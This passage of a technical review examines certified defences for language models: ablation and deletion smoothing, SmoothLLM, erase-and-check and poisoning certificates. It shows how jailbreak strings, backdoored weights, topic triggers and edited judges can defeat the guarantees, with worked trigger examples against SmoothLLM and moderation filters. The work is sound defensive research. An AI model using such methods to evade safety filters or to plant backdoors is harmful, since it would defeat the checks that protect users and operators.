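The margin at two changes is tiny, and in practice the vote share $p_A$ has to be estimated. This message has 15,504 possible subsets, but a long text has too many to run, so researchers sample them and use a lower confidence bound on $p_A$. If the top answer wins 950 of 1,000 votes, the 99.9% bound is about 0.92 and the radius drops to 1. If it wins 95,000 of 100,000, the bound is about 0.948 and the radius stays at 2. Either certificate holds with 99.9% confidence over the random draws.

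Keeping fewer tokens makes each sample less likely to include a changed one. If the smoothed model kept one token and the top class still won 95% of the votes, the radius would be 8, but few messages can be classified from one random word. A sample contains any particular token with probability $s/n$, so if samples keep half the tokens or more, a majority vote cannot certify even one change, even if the vote is unanimous.

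A safety filter can get a larger radius by dropping the majority rule. Delattre and colleagues certify only the verdict "unsafe" and require its vote share to stay above a threshold well below one half. With a threshold of 20%, the message in the example would have a radius of 4. However, the filter then also flags harmless messages on a minority of votes.

### Larger radii and other kinds of change

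Language models perform poorly on text with many missing words. CluCERT replaces the missing words with synonyms, groups the resulting texts by meaning and counts only the votes from the largest group. With ChatGPT-3.5 as the underlying model, CluCERT's average certified radius was 1.58 words for film reviews, 3.51 for news articles and 1.16 for mathematical word problems. RanMASK's averages were 1.24, 2.78 and 0.80, respectively.

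These gains are less well supported than the ablation bound. CluCERT multiplies the chance of a hit by a factor below 1, which it estimates by assuming that hits are roughly independent of the backbone's answer. This assumption is least plausible for the words that matter most to the answer, which are the ones an attacker would choose. The proof also requires two filled-in texts to be identical whenever their kept words are identical. But the paper's own example replaces a hidden word with a substitute for that word, so an attacker's change to the hidden word can still affect the filled-in text. Finally, the radius applies to the message after a language model has removed the less informative words. The reported radii are therefore better read as estimates than as proven bounds.

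Ablation compares texts position by position. It covers replaced tokens, but one inserted token shifts everything after it. Deleting tokens outright solves this, because two texts of different lengths can shrink to the same shorter text. Suppose the smoothed model deletes each token independently with probability $p$, and an attacker inserts $r$ tokens. With probability $p^r$ the deletion removes all the inserted tokens, and what remains of the original has the same distribution as before. Hence

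$$p_A(x') \ge p^r\, p_A(x).$$

With $p = 0.9$ and a vote share of 95%, the bound guarantees that the top answer stays the same after six insertions, since $0.9^6 \times 0.95 = 0.505$, but not after seven.

*AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) proves a certificate for any mix of insertions, deletions and replacements. It lets the deletion rate rise with the length of the text, because long texts can lose a larger share of their words and still be recognisable. This requires a more careful proof, since the original and altered texts may have different deletion rates. On four classification tasks with the language model RoBERTa, the average certified radius was more than 50% larger than with older methods, and clean accuracy was at most 2 points lower. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the number of edits is only a rough measure of change in meaning. A paraphrase can change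 nearly every word and so fall far outside any certified radius.

### Certified Semantic Smoothing

Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, applied ablation to jailbreaks. Their method, Certified Semantic Smoothing, always keeps the system prompt and chat template and hides random tokens only in the user's text. It masks these tokens from the model's attention, so the other tokens keep their positions. They also fine-tuned Llama 3 8B to judge requests from partial text.

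GCG is a widely used attack that uses a gradient-guided search to find a string of tokens to append to a harmful request. With 70% of the tokens kept, its attack success rate (ASR) fell from 84.2% to 1.2%. ASR fell from 68.9% to 0.8% for a second attack and from 72.1% to 1.5% for a third. These rates were measured in experiments and do not depend on the proof.

The certificate has a mistake in it. The main theorem prints the condition

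$$p_A - p_B > 1 - 2\rho,$$

where $p_B$ is the runner-up's share of the votes. The proof beneath it arrives at $p_A - p_B > 2 - 2\rho$, which is the standard bound, and then presents the two as the same. A later proposition in the paper uses the correct version, but the algorithm uses the weaker one. In the 20-token example, the printed condition would give a radius of 8 instead of 2.

The printed condition is unproved and also false, as a counterexample in the paper shows. The paper describes a Trojan backbone to show that the bound cannot be improved. This backbone behaves normally until a particular token is visible, then gives the attacker's answer. If the attacker puts that token in eight of the 20 positions, about 95% of the five-token samples contain it. The vote then changes from 95% for the right answer to about 95% against it, even though eight changes are within the supposedly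 safe radius.

The reported radii are also wrong. The paper reports an average of 14.6 tokens when the method keeps 70% of the text, but the correct radius at that setting is 0. When the method keeps 30%, a sample omits both of two changed tokens at most 49% of the time, so the correct radius is at most 1, whereas the paper reports 22.5. Even the weaker condition does not explain these figures, because it would allow at most seven changes at 70%, given a unanimous vote over the 100,000 samples that the paper specifies.

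The loss of accuracy in ordinary use is also unclear. At the recommended setting, accuracy on harmless questions is 94.1% in one table and 67.9% in another, though the paper names MMLU as the benchmark for both.

### SmoothLLM

Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothLLM*, proposed a different defense against jailbreaks. They found that randomly changing 10% of the characters in a string generated by GCG often stops it from working. SmoothLLM makes $N$ copies of the whole prompt, alters a random $q$% of the characters in each, and collects the model's replies. A judge labels each reply as jailbroken or not, and the system returns one of the replies with the majority label.

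When the defence used more than six copies of the prompt, with characters replaced at random, GCG's success rate fell from 98% to below 1% on Vicuna and from 51% to below 1% on Llama 2. Against PAIR, an attack in which a language model rewrites the request until the target complies, success on Vicuna and GPT-4 only halved. The defence also makes the model worse at ordinary tasks. With 20 copies and 5% of the characters altered, Llama 2's accuracy on common-sense questions dropped from 76.7% to 70.3%.

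The theory behind SmoothLLM differs in kind from an ablation certificate. Let $\alpha$ be the probability that one altered copy fails to produce a jailbreak. The number $X$ of copies that fail then follows a binomial distribution, and Robey and colleagues count the defence as successful if at least half of them do. Its probability of success is

$$\Pr(X \ge N/2), \qquad X \sim \mathrm{Binomial}(N, \alpha).$$

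To calculate $\alpha$, Robey and colleagues assume that the attack string is "$k$-unstable", meaning that it fails exactly when at least $k$ of its characters change. Then $\alpha$ is the chance that the random alterations change at least $k$ characters of the string.

The result gives a probability of stopping one attack string, provided the string is as fragile as assumed. It does not give a radius within which the defence holds for every $x'$, and an attacker is free to search for less fragile strings. Robey and colleagues tried such a search against a simplified version of the defence and found that it did no better than the ordinary attack, which is useful evidence for the defence but not a proof.

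Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested the assumption on Llama 2 and Vicuna, both with 7 billion parameters. Attack success fell steeply as more characters changed but never reached zero. For GCG on Llama 2 with $k$ randomly replaced characters, they fitted the curve

$$\mathrm{ASR}(k) \approx 0.292\,e^{-0.376k} + 0.013,$$

which levels off at 1.3%. PAIR declined more slowly and levelled off higher, probably because its persuasive text keeps its meaning when a few letters change.

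They therefore replaced the assumption with a weaker one, that an attack with at least $k$ altered characters still succeeds with probability at most $\varepsilon$. This gives

$$\alpha \ge (1-\varepsilon)\,\Pr(\text{at least } k \text{ characters of the attack string change}).$$

In their worked example, an organisation wants to stop GCG attacks on Llama 2 at least 95% of the time and accepts $\varepsilon = 0.05$. The fitted curve drops below 5% at $k = 6$. For a 240-character prompt with a 100-character attack string and 10% of characters altered, they conclude that ten copies are enough.

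According to the formula, ten copies would stop more than 99.9% of such attacks. That figure is unreliable because the fitted curve averages over many attack strings, while the formula applies to a single string. If one string in 20 survived every alteration and the others always failed, the average would still be 5%, but that one string would defeat the vote every time. Researchers also have to measure the curve again for each model and each attack, so the revised bound cannot cover an attack that nobody has seen.

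### Erase-and-check

GCG's strings are often about 20 tokens long, too long for the smoothing bounds. With a vote share of 95%, the deletion bound above covers 20 inserted tokens only if the smoothed model deletes about 97% of the text. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) avoids this problem by using the facts that the attacker adds tokens to a harmful request and that only one mistake, passing a harmful prompt as safe, needs a guarantee.

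Their procedure, erase-and-check, puts a safety filter in front of the model. In the simplest version it checks the prompt, then the prompt without its last token, then without its last two, and so on up to $d$ tokens. If the filter flags any of these versions, the system treats the prompt as harmful. Suppose an attacker appends a string $a$ of at most $d$ tokens to a harmful prompt $P$. One of the versions is then exactly $P$, so if the filter flags $P$, the procedure must flag $P + a$. For a filter with some randomness,

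$$\Pr[\text{procedure flags } P + a] \ge \Pr[\text{filter flags } P] \quad \text{for every } a \text{ with } |a| \le d.$$

The certified accuracy is thus the filter's accuracy on harmful prompts without any attack, so measuring it requires no adversarial examples. On requests from AdvBench, a standard collection of harmful instructions, it was 92% with Llama 2 as the filter and 100% with DistilBERT, a small classifier. DistilBERT was tested on 120 prompts after training on others from the same collection, so it may do worse on other kinds of requests.

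Without erasing, Kumar and colleagues could reduce the DistilBERT filter's detection rate to zero by adding 12 tokens. With erasing, the same filter provably detects all of those test prompts, whatever suffix of up to $d$ tokens is added.

The procedure does not guarantee that safe prompts are labelled correctly, and each extra check is another chance of a false alarm. When erasing up to 20 tokens, it still labelled at least 97% of safe prompts correctly with Llama 2 and 98% with DistilBERT.

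The number of checks depends on where the attacker may add tokens. Covering suffixes of up to 20 tokens takes 21 checks. If the attacker can scatter tokens anywhere, the procedure has to try erasing every subset up to the size limit, which means 60,460 versions of a 20-token input when up to six tokens are erased. In the experiments, checking one prompt against six scattered tokens took 28 seconds even with the small classifier. The proof covers only added tokens, so it does not apply if an attacker rewords the request.

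### What each proof needs from the model

| Method | Changes covered | What the proof needs from the model or the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ablation smoothing | Up to $R$ replaced tokens | Nothing |
| AdaptDel | Up to $R$ inserted, deleted or replaced tokens | Nothing |
| Certified Semantic Smoothing, with the corrected bound | Up to $R$ replaced tokens in the user's text | Nothing |
| CluCERT | Up to $R$ replaced words in the shortened text | Hits roughly independent of the answer; fillers that depend only on the kept words |
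| SmoothLLM | None for certain; a probability for one attack string | An attack that fails when enough characters change |
| Erase-and-check | Up to $d$ added tokens | A filter that flags the harmful prompt before the attack |

A smoothing proof holds for any fixed backbone, including the Trojan one in the counterexample, because the only fact it uses about the model is the vote share $p_A$. The issuer measures that share by running the model on $x$, so the certificate applies to whatever parameters were loaded at the time, edited or not.

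## Why the guarantee does not cover edited weights

A smoothing certificate compares the loaded model's output on one input with its output on nearby inputs. Someone who runs a downloaded checkpoint wants to know whether the loaded model behaves like the one its developer meant to release, which the certificate does not check.

### The missing premise

Let $\theta$ be the untampered parameters, $\theta'$ the deployed ones, and $g$ the complete system with its vote. The certificate proves that

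$$g_{\theta'}(x') = g_{\theta'}(x) \quad \text{for every } x' \text{ with } D(x,x') \le R.$$

The user wants to know that

$$g_{\theta'}(x') = g_{\theta}(x) \quad \text{for every } x' \text{ with } D(x,x') \le R.$$

The second statement follows from the first if the two models agree on the unaltered input:

$$g_{\theta'}(x) = g_{\theta}(x).$$

This premise is clean agreement. It is also necessary, because setting $x' = x$ in the user's statement gives this equation. The user's statement is therefore equivalent to the certificate and clean agreement together.

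An input-space method cannot prove clean agreement, because it calculates the votes and the radius only from $\theta'$, $x$ and some random draws. Suppose the developer trained and released the file $\theta'$, so $\theta' = \theta$ and clean agreement is trivially true. An attacker could have made the same file from a model that answers $x$ differently, in which case clean agreement would be false. The method performs the same calculation and produces the same radius in both cases. A proof of clean agreement therefore has to use information about $\theta$ or about how the file was made.

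The two models must also agree on the result of the vote. Papers on weight editing usually measure clean accuracy on complete texts, but in ablation smoothing the backbone reads only shortened versions of a message. Rank-one edits can have strong unintended effects on unusual inputs, such as a message with three quarters of its words missing. High clean accuracy on complete texts is therefore only indirect evidence that the smoothed models agree on clean inputs.

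### One message, four cases

Suppose the 20-token message from the earlier example is harmful, and a moderation filter should label it "unsafe". As before, the filter takes a vote over random five-token samples, and "unsafe" wins 95% of the vote, which gives a certified radius of two. An attacker edits the backbone so that it outputs "safe" whenever its input contains a trigger.

| Certificate computed on | Model deployed | Trigger | Result |
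|---|---|---|---|
| Original weights | Edited weights | One token | The certificate does not apply |
| Edited weights | Edited weights | One token, in three places | The change is outside the radius |
| Edited weights | Edited weights | Already in the message | The certificate covers the wrong answer |
| Edited weights | Edited weights | One token | The trigger fails |

The proof fails when the developer certifies the original weights but the edited ones go into service, because it assumes that two identical shortened texts get the same answer. That is true of one backbone but not of two different ones. Suppose the edit weakens the filter on shortened texts, so that "unsafe" wins only 60% of the votes on the untriggered message. The answer is still right, and a quick test would reveal nothing. The attacker then replaces one token with the trigger, which appears in a quarter of the samples.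 If all of those samples switch to "safe", and "unsafe" was as common among them as among the rest, its share drops to $0.75 \times 0.60 = 45\%$ and the filter passes the message. Anyone who relies on the certified accuracy in a downloaded model's card faces this risk unless they know that the file is the one the developer tested.

A trigger can also be longer than the certified radius. If the attacker puts the trigger token in three places, only 40% of the five-token samples omit it, so "unsafe" keeps at most 40% of the votes. The certificate is still correct because it covers only two changes. In practice, smoothing can still stop some long triggers. If the backbone reacts only to a complete four-word phrase, the vote hardly changes, because only about one in a thousand five-token samples contains the whole phrase. The certificate cannot guarantee this protection, because its proof must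 also hold for a backbone that reacts to any part of the phrase.

Sometimes the trigger is already in $x$. If the trigger is a topic, such as a particular company, an ordinary message about that company activates the backdoor. The backbone may detect the topic from almost any five tokens and output "safe" in 95% of the samples. The filter then certifies "safe" with a radius of 2, so changing up to two tokens cannot restore the right answer.

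An attacker can produce the same situation with a repeated token, because a working filter receives only one text, calculates a radius around it, and has no way to identify the original message. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, stress that a certificate measures the distance to the nearest input with a different answer, and that an input someone has already attacked can have a certificate too. A certificate therefore does not indicate whether an attack has taken place. *Authority Backdoor* (2025) even combines randomized smoothing with a deliberate backdoor meant to protect a model's ownership.

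In the last case, the trigger is one token that the message does not contain, and the certificate is computed from the edited weights. The trigger can then change at most a quarter of the votes. "Unsafe" keeps at least 70%, so the filter still gives the right answer. The certificate guarantees that the weight-space backdoor fails on that input, and it requires no knowledge of the trigger or of how the attacker edited the weights.

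However, the guarantee applies to the untriggered message. Although the filter answers correctly, an operator who receives only the triggered version sees a vote of perhaps 70%, which is too low to certify the answer against even one change.

### Certifying and testing the edited model

The operator can compute the certificate on the edited file. In the first case, this shows that the protection is gone, because the filter has a certified radius of 0 with 60% of the votes. The operator can also test the edited filter on labelled messages. If it gives the right answer to a message with a radius of 2, then no trigger that replaces one or two tokens works on that message. Neither check requires the untampered model, but they do not help with longer triggers or with new messages whose right answer is unknown.

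An auditor who has the original model can measure clean agreement directly. Suppose the auditor draws 10,000 messages at random from ordinary traffic, runs both smoothed filters on them and finds no disagreement. If the filters disagreed on more than 0.03% of such traffic, the test would have revealed it with a probability of at least 95%. The auditor can combine this result with the certificates. Let $c$ be the share of messages with a certified radius of at least $R$, and $\delta$ the share on which the two models disagree. Then

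$$\Pr\big[g_{\theta'}(x') = g_\theta(x) \text{ for all } x' \text{ within } R\big] \;\ge\; c - \delta,$$

where the probability is over ordinary messages $x$. If 80% of the messages have the certificate, at least 79.97% have the protection that the user wanted.

This is a substantial result, but it is an average over ordinary traffic, and an attacker can write messages unlike any in the sample. The sample can also miss rare topics. If one message in 100,000 concerns the triggering topic, a sample of 10,000 will contain no such message about 90% of the time. The edited filter could then be wrong about every message on that topic and still pass the test. The audit also requires a trusted copy of the original model, and someone who has one can usually deploy it instead.

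Comparing the original and edited models' accuracies is easier but much weaker, because two models with similar accuracy can still disagree on many inputs. GPT-6 Astra's edit of the fine-tuned news classifier lowered clean accuracy by only 0.29 points. But if the two models made their mistakes on different articles, they would disagree on 10.7% of all articles, the sum of their error rates.

Tanveer compared an edited Phi-2 model with the original on eight prompts, and the two agreed on all eight. Even if those prompts had been a random sample, eight agreements would rule out only a disagreement rate above about 31%, at 95% confidence. Tanveer also measured how far the models' next-token probabilities differed and found an average KL divergence of 0.000015. Two copies of GPT-2 that Tanveer fine-tuned in the same way, but with different random seeds, differed by 0.0566, nearly 3,800 times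 as much. As Tanveer notes, this compares different models and does not establish a normal range for Phi-2. It does suggest that a test lenient enough to accept an honest retraining of a model could also accept a backdoored edit.

### Whether this is a flaw or a matter of scope

One can fairly object that none of this is an error in the theorem, since a proof about altered inputs does not cover altered weights. Cullen and colleagues explicitly list backdoors among the attacks outside the usual definitions of certified robustness. They also consider the related replies that partial protection is better than none, and that certification researchers are not responsible for what users expect because the methods are still meant for specialists.

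They answer that the word "guarantee" encourages people to neglect other security measures, and that non-specialists will overestimate what a certificate covers. This prediction about behavior is plausible, but they report no study of people who use certificates.

It is mathematically correct to reply that edited weights are outside a certificate's scope. In practice, a certificate should therefore identify the exact file it was computed on, and anyone who relies on it needs separate evidence about that file. Merging, compressing or fine-tuning a model produces a different file, and the old certificates do not carry over to it, even if everyone involved was honest.

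Anyone whose stated aim is to protect users of poisoned checkpoints cannot give this reply. *Certifying Language Model Robustness with Fuzzed Randomized Smoothing* (He, Yin and colleagues, 2025) has this aim. Its definition of a robust model requires the poisoned model to give the same answer on an altered input as the clean model gives on the original, which is the user's statement above.

The defence starts when the user fine-tunes the suspect checkpoint. It adds random noise to the weights in the layers nearest the output during and after fine-tuning, producing 20 slightly different copies of the model. A search then looks for the parts of the input most likely to contain a trigger. The system randomises those parts more heavily before the copies vote.

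The proof assumes that the smoothed model gives the clean model's answer on every benign input. The method was supposed to secure this property, called clean agreement. He and colleagues say that the noise approximately guarantees it if the learning rate, the size of each training step, is small enough. But fine-tuning starts from the poisoned weights, so smaller steps keep the model closer to those weights and do not by themselves bring it nearer to the clean model.

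Their results show that the assumption does not hold exactly. They applied the defence to BERT models poisoned by different attacks and tested them on the same film-review sentences. Without triggers, accuracy was 82.4% after an attack with RIPPLe, the method of Kurita and colleagues, and 91.6% after one with BadPre. If both defended models always agreed with the clean model on untriggered inputs, their accuracies would be equal. The gap of 9.3 points means that at least one of them disagreed with the clean model on at least 4.6% of the inputs.

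In practice, the method was more accurate on triggered inputs than all eight rival defences in the comparison. Accuracy with the trigger was 73.3% for the RIPPLe model and 91.0% for the BadPre model. On Llama 3 8B, RIPPLe's trigger lowered accuracy from 89.8% to 84.8%. The reported attack success rates (ASRs) are harder to interpret. For BERT with RIPPLe, the rate was 45.1%. This and the 73.3% accuracy add up to more than 100%, which is possible under the paper's definitions only if some test inputs already had the attacker's target as their correct label.

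### How an edit can undermine SmoothLLM

SmoothLLM's guarantee also assumes that the attack string is fragile. Robey and colleagues define this fragility "with respect to that LLM", so it depends on both the string and the weights. The strings they tested exploited accidental weaknesses in Vicuna and Llama 2, whereas an attacker who edits the weights can choose the trigger first and then make the model respond to it.

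A short trigger is a problem even if a single altered character disables it. Take a harmful request of 240 characters that includes the two-character trigger "cf", and let SmoothLLM alter 10% of the characters. Both characters of the trigger survive in about 81% of the copies. Suppose the model complies whenever the trigger is intact and refuses otherwise. With ten copies, the earlier formula puts SmoothLLM's probability of success at

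$$\Pr(X \ge 5), \quad X \sim \mathrm{Binomial}(10,\, 0.19), \qquad \text{which is about } 2.7\%.$$

The same formula gave more than 99.9% for the 100-character string in Kumarappan and Mehrotra's example. The results differ because a long string almost always gets several changes, while a short trigger usually gets none.

If the trigger is a topic or a style of writing, altering characters may not reliably disable it without making the text unreadable. If an edit has removed the model's refusals altogether, the premise fails even without a trigger, because breaking the attack string still leaves a harmful request, which the model now answers.

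In their survey, Zhou and colleagues describe a backdoor detector based on the opposite assumption. It flags an input as poisoned if the model's prediction stays stable when the input changes. Attack strings found by search may well be fragile while installed triggers are stable, so a defence tuned to one kind can do badly against the other.

Kumarappan and Mehrotra fit a curve of attack success, but this would not necessarily expose an edit to the weights. The curve describes only the attack strings tested, so if none of them contains the trigger, the backdoor will not affect the result.

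SmoothLLM also depends on the judge that decides which replies are jailbroken. Robey and colleagues allow several kinds of judge, including another language model or a neural classifier. A judge with edited weights could label every reply harmless. The majority label would then be "harmless", and the system could return any of the replies, whatever they contained.

### How an edit can undermine erase-and-check

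Erase-and-check works better against appended triggers. Suppose an edited safety filter passes any harmful prompt that ends with a certain word. The procedure also runs the filter on the prompt without that word, and the filter flags it if it behaves normally when the trigger is absent. The inequality that Kumar and colleagues prove is valid for any filter, including a backdoored one. With a limit of 20 erased tokens, it covers appended triggers of up to 20 tokens, compared with a radius of two tokens in the smoothing example. Covering a trigger at the beginning of the prompt requires one of the slower versions that also erase tokens there.

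Editing the filter's weights can lower the right-hand side of the inequality, which is the probability that the filter flags the harmful prompt before anyone adds anything to it. If the trigger is a topic that belongs to the request, erasing tokens from the end will not remove the trigger without also removing the request. The edited filter passes the original prompt, so the guaranteed detection rate for that prompt is zero.

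Average accuracy on a standard test set may not reveal that an edited filter misses harmful prompts on the attacker's topic. Kumar and colleagues tested their Llama 2 filter on 520 harmful prompts and estimated its accuracy to within one percentage point. If five of those prompts concerned the attacker's topic and the edited filter missed all of them, accuracy would fall by at most 0.96 points, which is less than the margin of error.

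The Llama 2 filter has some protection against clumsy edits because the procedure treats a prompt as safe only if the filter's reply contains a phrase such as "Not harmful", and flags every other prompt. An edit that only makes the filter produce nonsense would therefore cause false alarms rather than let harmful prompts through.

Kumar and colleagues built their other filter by fine-tuning a DistilBERT model they downloaded from Hugging Face. Nothing suggests that anyone had tampered with it, but anyone who repeats the procedure also has to trust a downloaded checkpoint.

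An attacker can also edit the chat model behind the filter, and then even a perfect filter may not help. The Lazarus attack of Zeng and colleagues made agents issue an attacker's command during ordinary work. A filter that looks for harmful requests can't catch an attack when the user's request is harmless and the harm comes from the model's output.

### What recent defence papers assume about the weights

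Most certified defences limit the attacker to changing the input and do not discuss where the weights came from. In the threat model for Certified Semantic Smoothing, Cheng and colleagues give the attacker "full white-box access to the model" but allow changes only to tokens in the user's text. White-box access here lets the attacker read the weights and use them to plan an attack, but not alter them. Delattre and colleagues, who certify filters for messages that combine text and images, let the attacker change tokens and pixels while the classifier stays fixed.

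Kumarappan and Mehrotra assume an "aligned" language model, meaning one that its developers have already trained to refuse harmful requests. Their attacker writes a prompt and cannot see which characters the defence will alter. SmoothLLM's guarantee depends on the model being aligned, because the defence relies on the model to refuse once the alterations break the attack string.

Two recent papers, whose defences are tested but not certified, state the assumption more openly. *AISA* (2026) assumes in its main threat model that the attacker "cannot modify the target model's parameters or architecture". The researchers also tested some models that they had adversarially fine-tuned or whose safety-related activations they had removed, but they treat these as extreme cases outside that threat model. *AlcaTRAz* (2026) describes a defence that rewrites prompts before they reach the model, and explicitly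 excludes fine-tuning and manipulation of the model's internal representations.

The assumption can also be hidden in a probability calculation. *SMSR* (Sharma, 2026) certifies an AI agent's memory, the store of notes from past conversations that the agent consults when answering. The attacker adds false notes "without ever modifying model weights or application code". The defence cryptographically signs each legitimate note, which keeps out anyone who lacks the key. To limit the damage from a legitimate user who plants false notes, it retrieves 20 notes, gives the model a random five, repeats this five times and takes a majority vote.

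With one false note among the 20, a sample contains it with probability one quarter. A malicious answer wins if at least three of the five runs produce one, so Sharma bounds its probability by

$$\sum_{i=3}^{5}\binom{5}{i}\,0.25^{\,i}\;0.75^{\,5-i} \approx 10.4\%.$$

In 450 trials the measured rate was 8.0%. The calculation assumes that a run with only genuine notes never produces the malicious answer. A backdoored model violates that assumption if the trigger is in the user's question, since it can then give the malicious answer in all five runs. The formula contains only the numbers of notes and runs, so the bound would stay at 10.4% even if the attack succeeded every time. Ablation smoothing, by contrast, measures the loaded model's votes before calculating a radius.

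## Certificates against poisoned training, and their assumption about the starting checkpoint

An input-space certificate treats the weights as fixed. Poisoning certificates let the weights vary, but only as a result of changes to the training data. Let $A$ be a training procedure that turns a dataset $D$ and starting weights $\theta_0$ into a finished model. A poisoning certificate with budget $k$ is the statement

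$$\text{for every } D' \text{ with } d(D, D') \le k: \quad g_{A(D',\,\theta_0)}(x) = g_{A(D,\,\theta_0)}(x),$$

where $d$ measures how much the two datasets differ. The procedure $A$ and the starting weights $\theta_0$ are the same on both sides. Papers usually leave $\theta_0$ out of the notation, although most people who train a language model start from a checkpoint that someone else made.

Poisoned training data can shrink the radii that an input-space certificate guarantees. In *How Robust are Randomized Smoothing based Defenses to Data Poisoning?*, Mehra, Kailkhura and colleagues (2020) made imperceptible changes to correctly labelled training images to reduce the certified radii of one class. The average radius for that class fell by more than 30%, even though the victim used training methods designed for randomized smoothing. Ordinary poisoning had barely affected those methods. On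 a set of small photographs, it cut a standard model's accuracy on the target class from 92.7% to 0.4%, but reduced the accuracy of a model trained on noisy images only from 88.8% to 88.4%. The smaller radii were still correct for the poisoned models, but clean data would have given larger ones, and certifying the finished model does not reveal that loss.

### Smoothing over the whole training run

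The first attempts to certify models against backdoor poisoning extended randomized smoothing from the input to the training set. In *On Certifying Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via Randomized Smoothing*, Wang, Cao and colleagues (2020) treated training a classifier and then classifying an image as a single function of the training set and the test image. They added random noise to both many times, trained a new classifier each time, and took a vote among the classifiers' predictions. The usual smoothing proof then applies, because the noisy versions of a clean dataset and a slightly poisoned one largely overlap.

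The experiment used 100 black-and-white training images of the handwritten digits 1 and 7. The noise left each pixel and label unchanged with probability 0.9, and the vote combined the predictions of 10,000 small networks. For 36% of the test images, the vote gave the correct digit and provably would still do so after any two changes to pixels or labels.

Two changes are very few among the 79,284 values in the training set and test image combined. Even a minimal backdoor can exceed that budget, because adding a one-pixel trigger and a wrong label to a single training image uses both changes, and adding the trigger to the test image requires a third. Wang and colleagues concluded that existing smoothing methods had limited effectiveness against backdoors.

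Weber, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *RAB*, added Gaussian noise to the training images instead. If the attacker adds a pattern $\delta_i$ to the $i$-th training image, the vote gives the same answer as it would without the patterns whenever

$$\sqrt{\sum_i \|\delta_i\|^2} \;<\; \frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big),$$

where $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the vote shares of the top two answers. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and shares of 95% and 5%, the limit is 0.82. All the poisoned images share this budget, so if the attacker puts one pattern into $r$ images, the limit for each is $0.82/\sqrt{r}$. For 100 images that is 0.08, while turning a single pixel from black to white is a change of 1. The certificate thus covers only faint patterns.

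RAB compares the poisoned dataset with one that lacks the patterns but keeps the attacker's false labels, so a model trained on the second dataset isn't entirely clean either. Weber and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who only flips labels could still do harm.

In *CROWD*, Sun, Sen and Ruan (2024) adapted the approach to text by randomly replacing words in the training set with synonyms. All these methods require the defender to train many models on noisy data, which takes a lot of compute for a large language model.

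### Training on separate parts of the data

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (2020), by Levine and Feizi, avoids noise altogether. The defender divides the training examples into parts that don't overlap, trains one model on each part, and takes a vote. Adding or removing one example affects one part and therefore one model. In the worst case that model switches its vote from the top answer to the runner-up, which narrows the gap between them by two. If the top answer has $V_1$ votes and the runner-up $V_2$, the result survives $k$ such changes as long as

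$$V_1 - V_2 \ge 2k + 1.$$

Suppose nine models vote 7 to 2. Two changes can at worst make the vote 5 to 4, but a third can make it 4 to 5. The gap of 5 therefore certifies the answer against two changes.

This argument holds even if the attacker completely controls the affected models. It also applies whether the defender starts from a clean dataset or a poisoned one, so the defender doesn't need a clean dataset. If models trained on a possibly poisoned dataset vote with a gap of 5, any clean dataset within two changes of it would have led to the same answer. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024) acknowledges that partition methods like this one scale to larger models than those it considers.

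This vote is difficult to use against backdoor attacks because they usually poison many examples. *TextGuard* (Pei, Jia and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a dataset of 5,823 messages labelled toxic or normal. Poisoning 1% of them affects about 58 messages, so the vote would need more than 116 models, each trained on about 50 messages.

### Dividing the words instead of the examples

TextGuard divides the vocabulary into $m$ groups using a hash function, which always gives the same output for the same word. Each training text becomes $m$ shorter texts with the same label, one for each group, and the defender trains one classifier per group. The defender divides each test message the same way before the classifiers vote. Within each group the words appear in a fixed order, so an attacker cannot use word order as a trigger.

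A trigger word such as "cf" ends up in the same group in every text, whether the attacker has poisoned ten examples or ten thousand. A trigger made of $|e|$ words can thus corrupt at most $|e|$ of the classifiers. If $M_c$ is the number of votes for label $c$, the winning label $y$ is safe when

$$|e| \;\le\; \frac{M_y - \max_{c \ne y}\big(M_c + \mathbf{1}[y > c]\big)}{2},$$

where the indicator $\mathbf{1}[y > c]$ accounts for ties, which go to the label with the lower number. With seven groups and a vote of 6 to 1, the answer is safe against two trigger words, which leave it at 4 to 3 in the worst case. A unanimous vote is safe against three, and no vote of seven classifiers can certify more.

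With more groups, the certificate covers longer triggers, but each classifier receives less of the text. The film reviews in the experiments average 19 words, so with seven groups each classifier receives fewer than three words on average.

The results below are for the toxic-message dataset with seven groups. They cover only messages whose correct label is not the attacker's target.

| Words in the trigger | No defence, 10% poisoned: accuracy under attack | TextGuard, 10% poisoned: certified accuracy | TextGuard, 30% poisoned: certified accuracy |
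|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96.9% | 76.1% | 39.0% |
| 1 | 0.1% | 56.2% | 22.5% |
| 2 | 0.0% | 32.2% | 11.8% |
| 3 | 0.0% | 12.3% | 3.5% |

The guarantee is valid, but obtaining it greatly reduces accuracy. Certified accuracy falls as the number of poisoned messages rises, even though that number does not appear in the bound. As in RAB, this happens because the comparison model also trains on the attacker's false labels and gets worse as they become more common.

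Dividing the words works much better than dividing the examples. With 1% of the data poisoned and a one-word trigger, Pei and colleagues measured a certified accuracy of 62.3% for toxic messages when they divided the words, compared with 12.4% for Deep Partition Aggregation, which divides the examples. The figures were 39.0% and 0% for film reviews, and 75.9% and 0% for news topics.

Pei and colleagues also tested a more accurate variant in which each classifier reads the whole test message. With 10% of the data poisoned, the attack success rate (ASR) on toxic messages was 12.1% for an inserted trigger word and 44.2% for an attack that rewrites sentences into a particular grammatical form. The guarantee does not cover this variant, because a trigger word in the message reaches every classifier.

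### Certificates for generated text

In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) applied partition voting to models that write free text. The models vote on every token, and a change to one token can alter all the later ones. Many changes are harmless, such as "To" in place of "You" at the start of an answer. Ghitu and Wicker therefore distinguish stability (no token changes) from validity (the attacker cannot produce a particular harmful token or phrase).

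Suppose 100 models give 61 votes to one token, 29 to a second and 10 to a harmful third. The gap of 32 between the first two tokens certifies stability against 15 changed examples. The attacker has to move 26 votes from the first token to the third to make the harmful token win, so validity holds for up to 25 changes.

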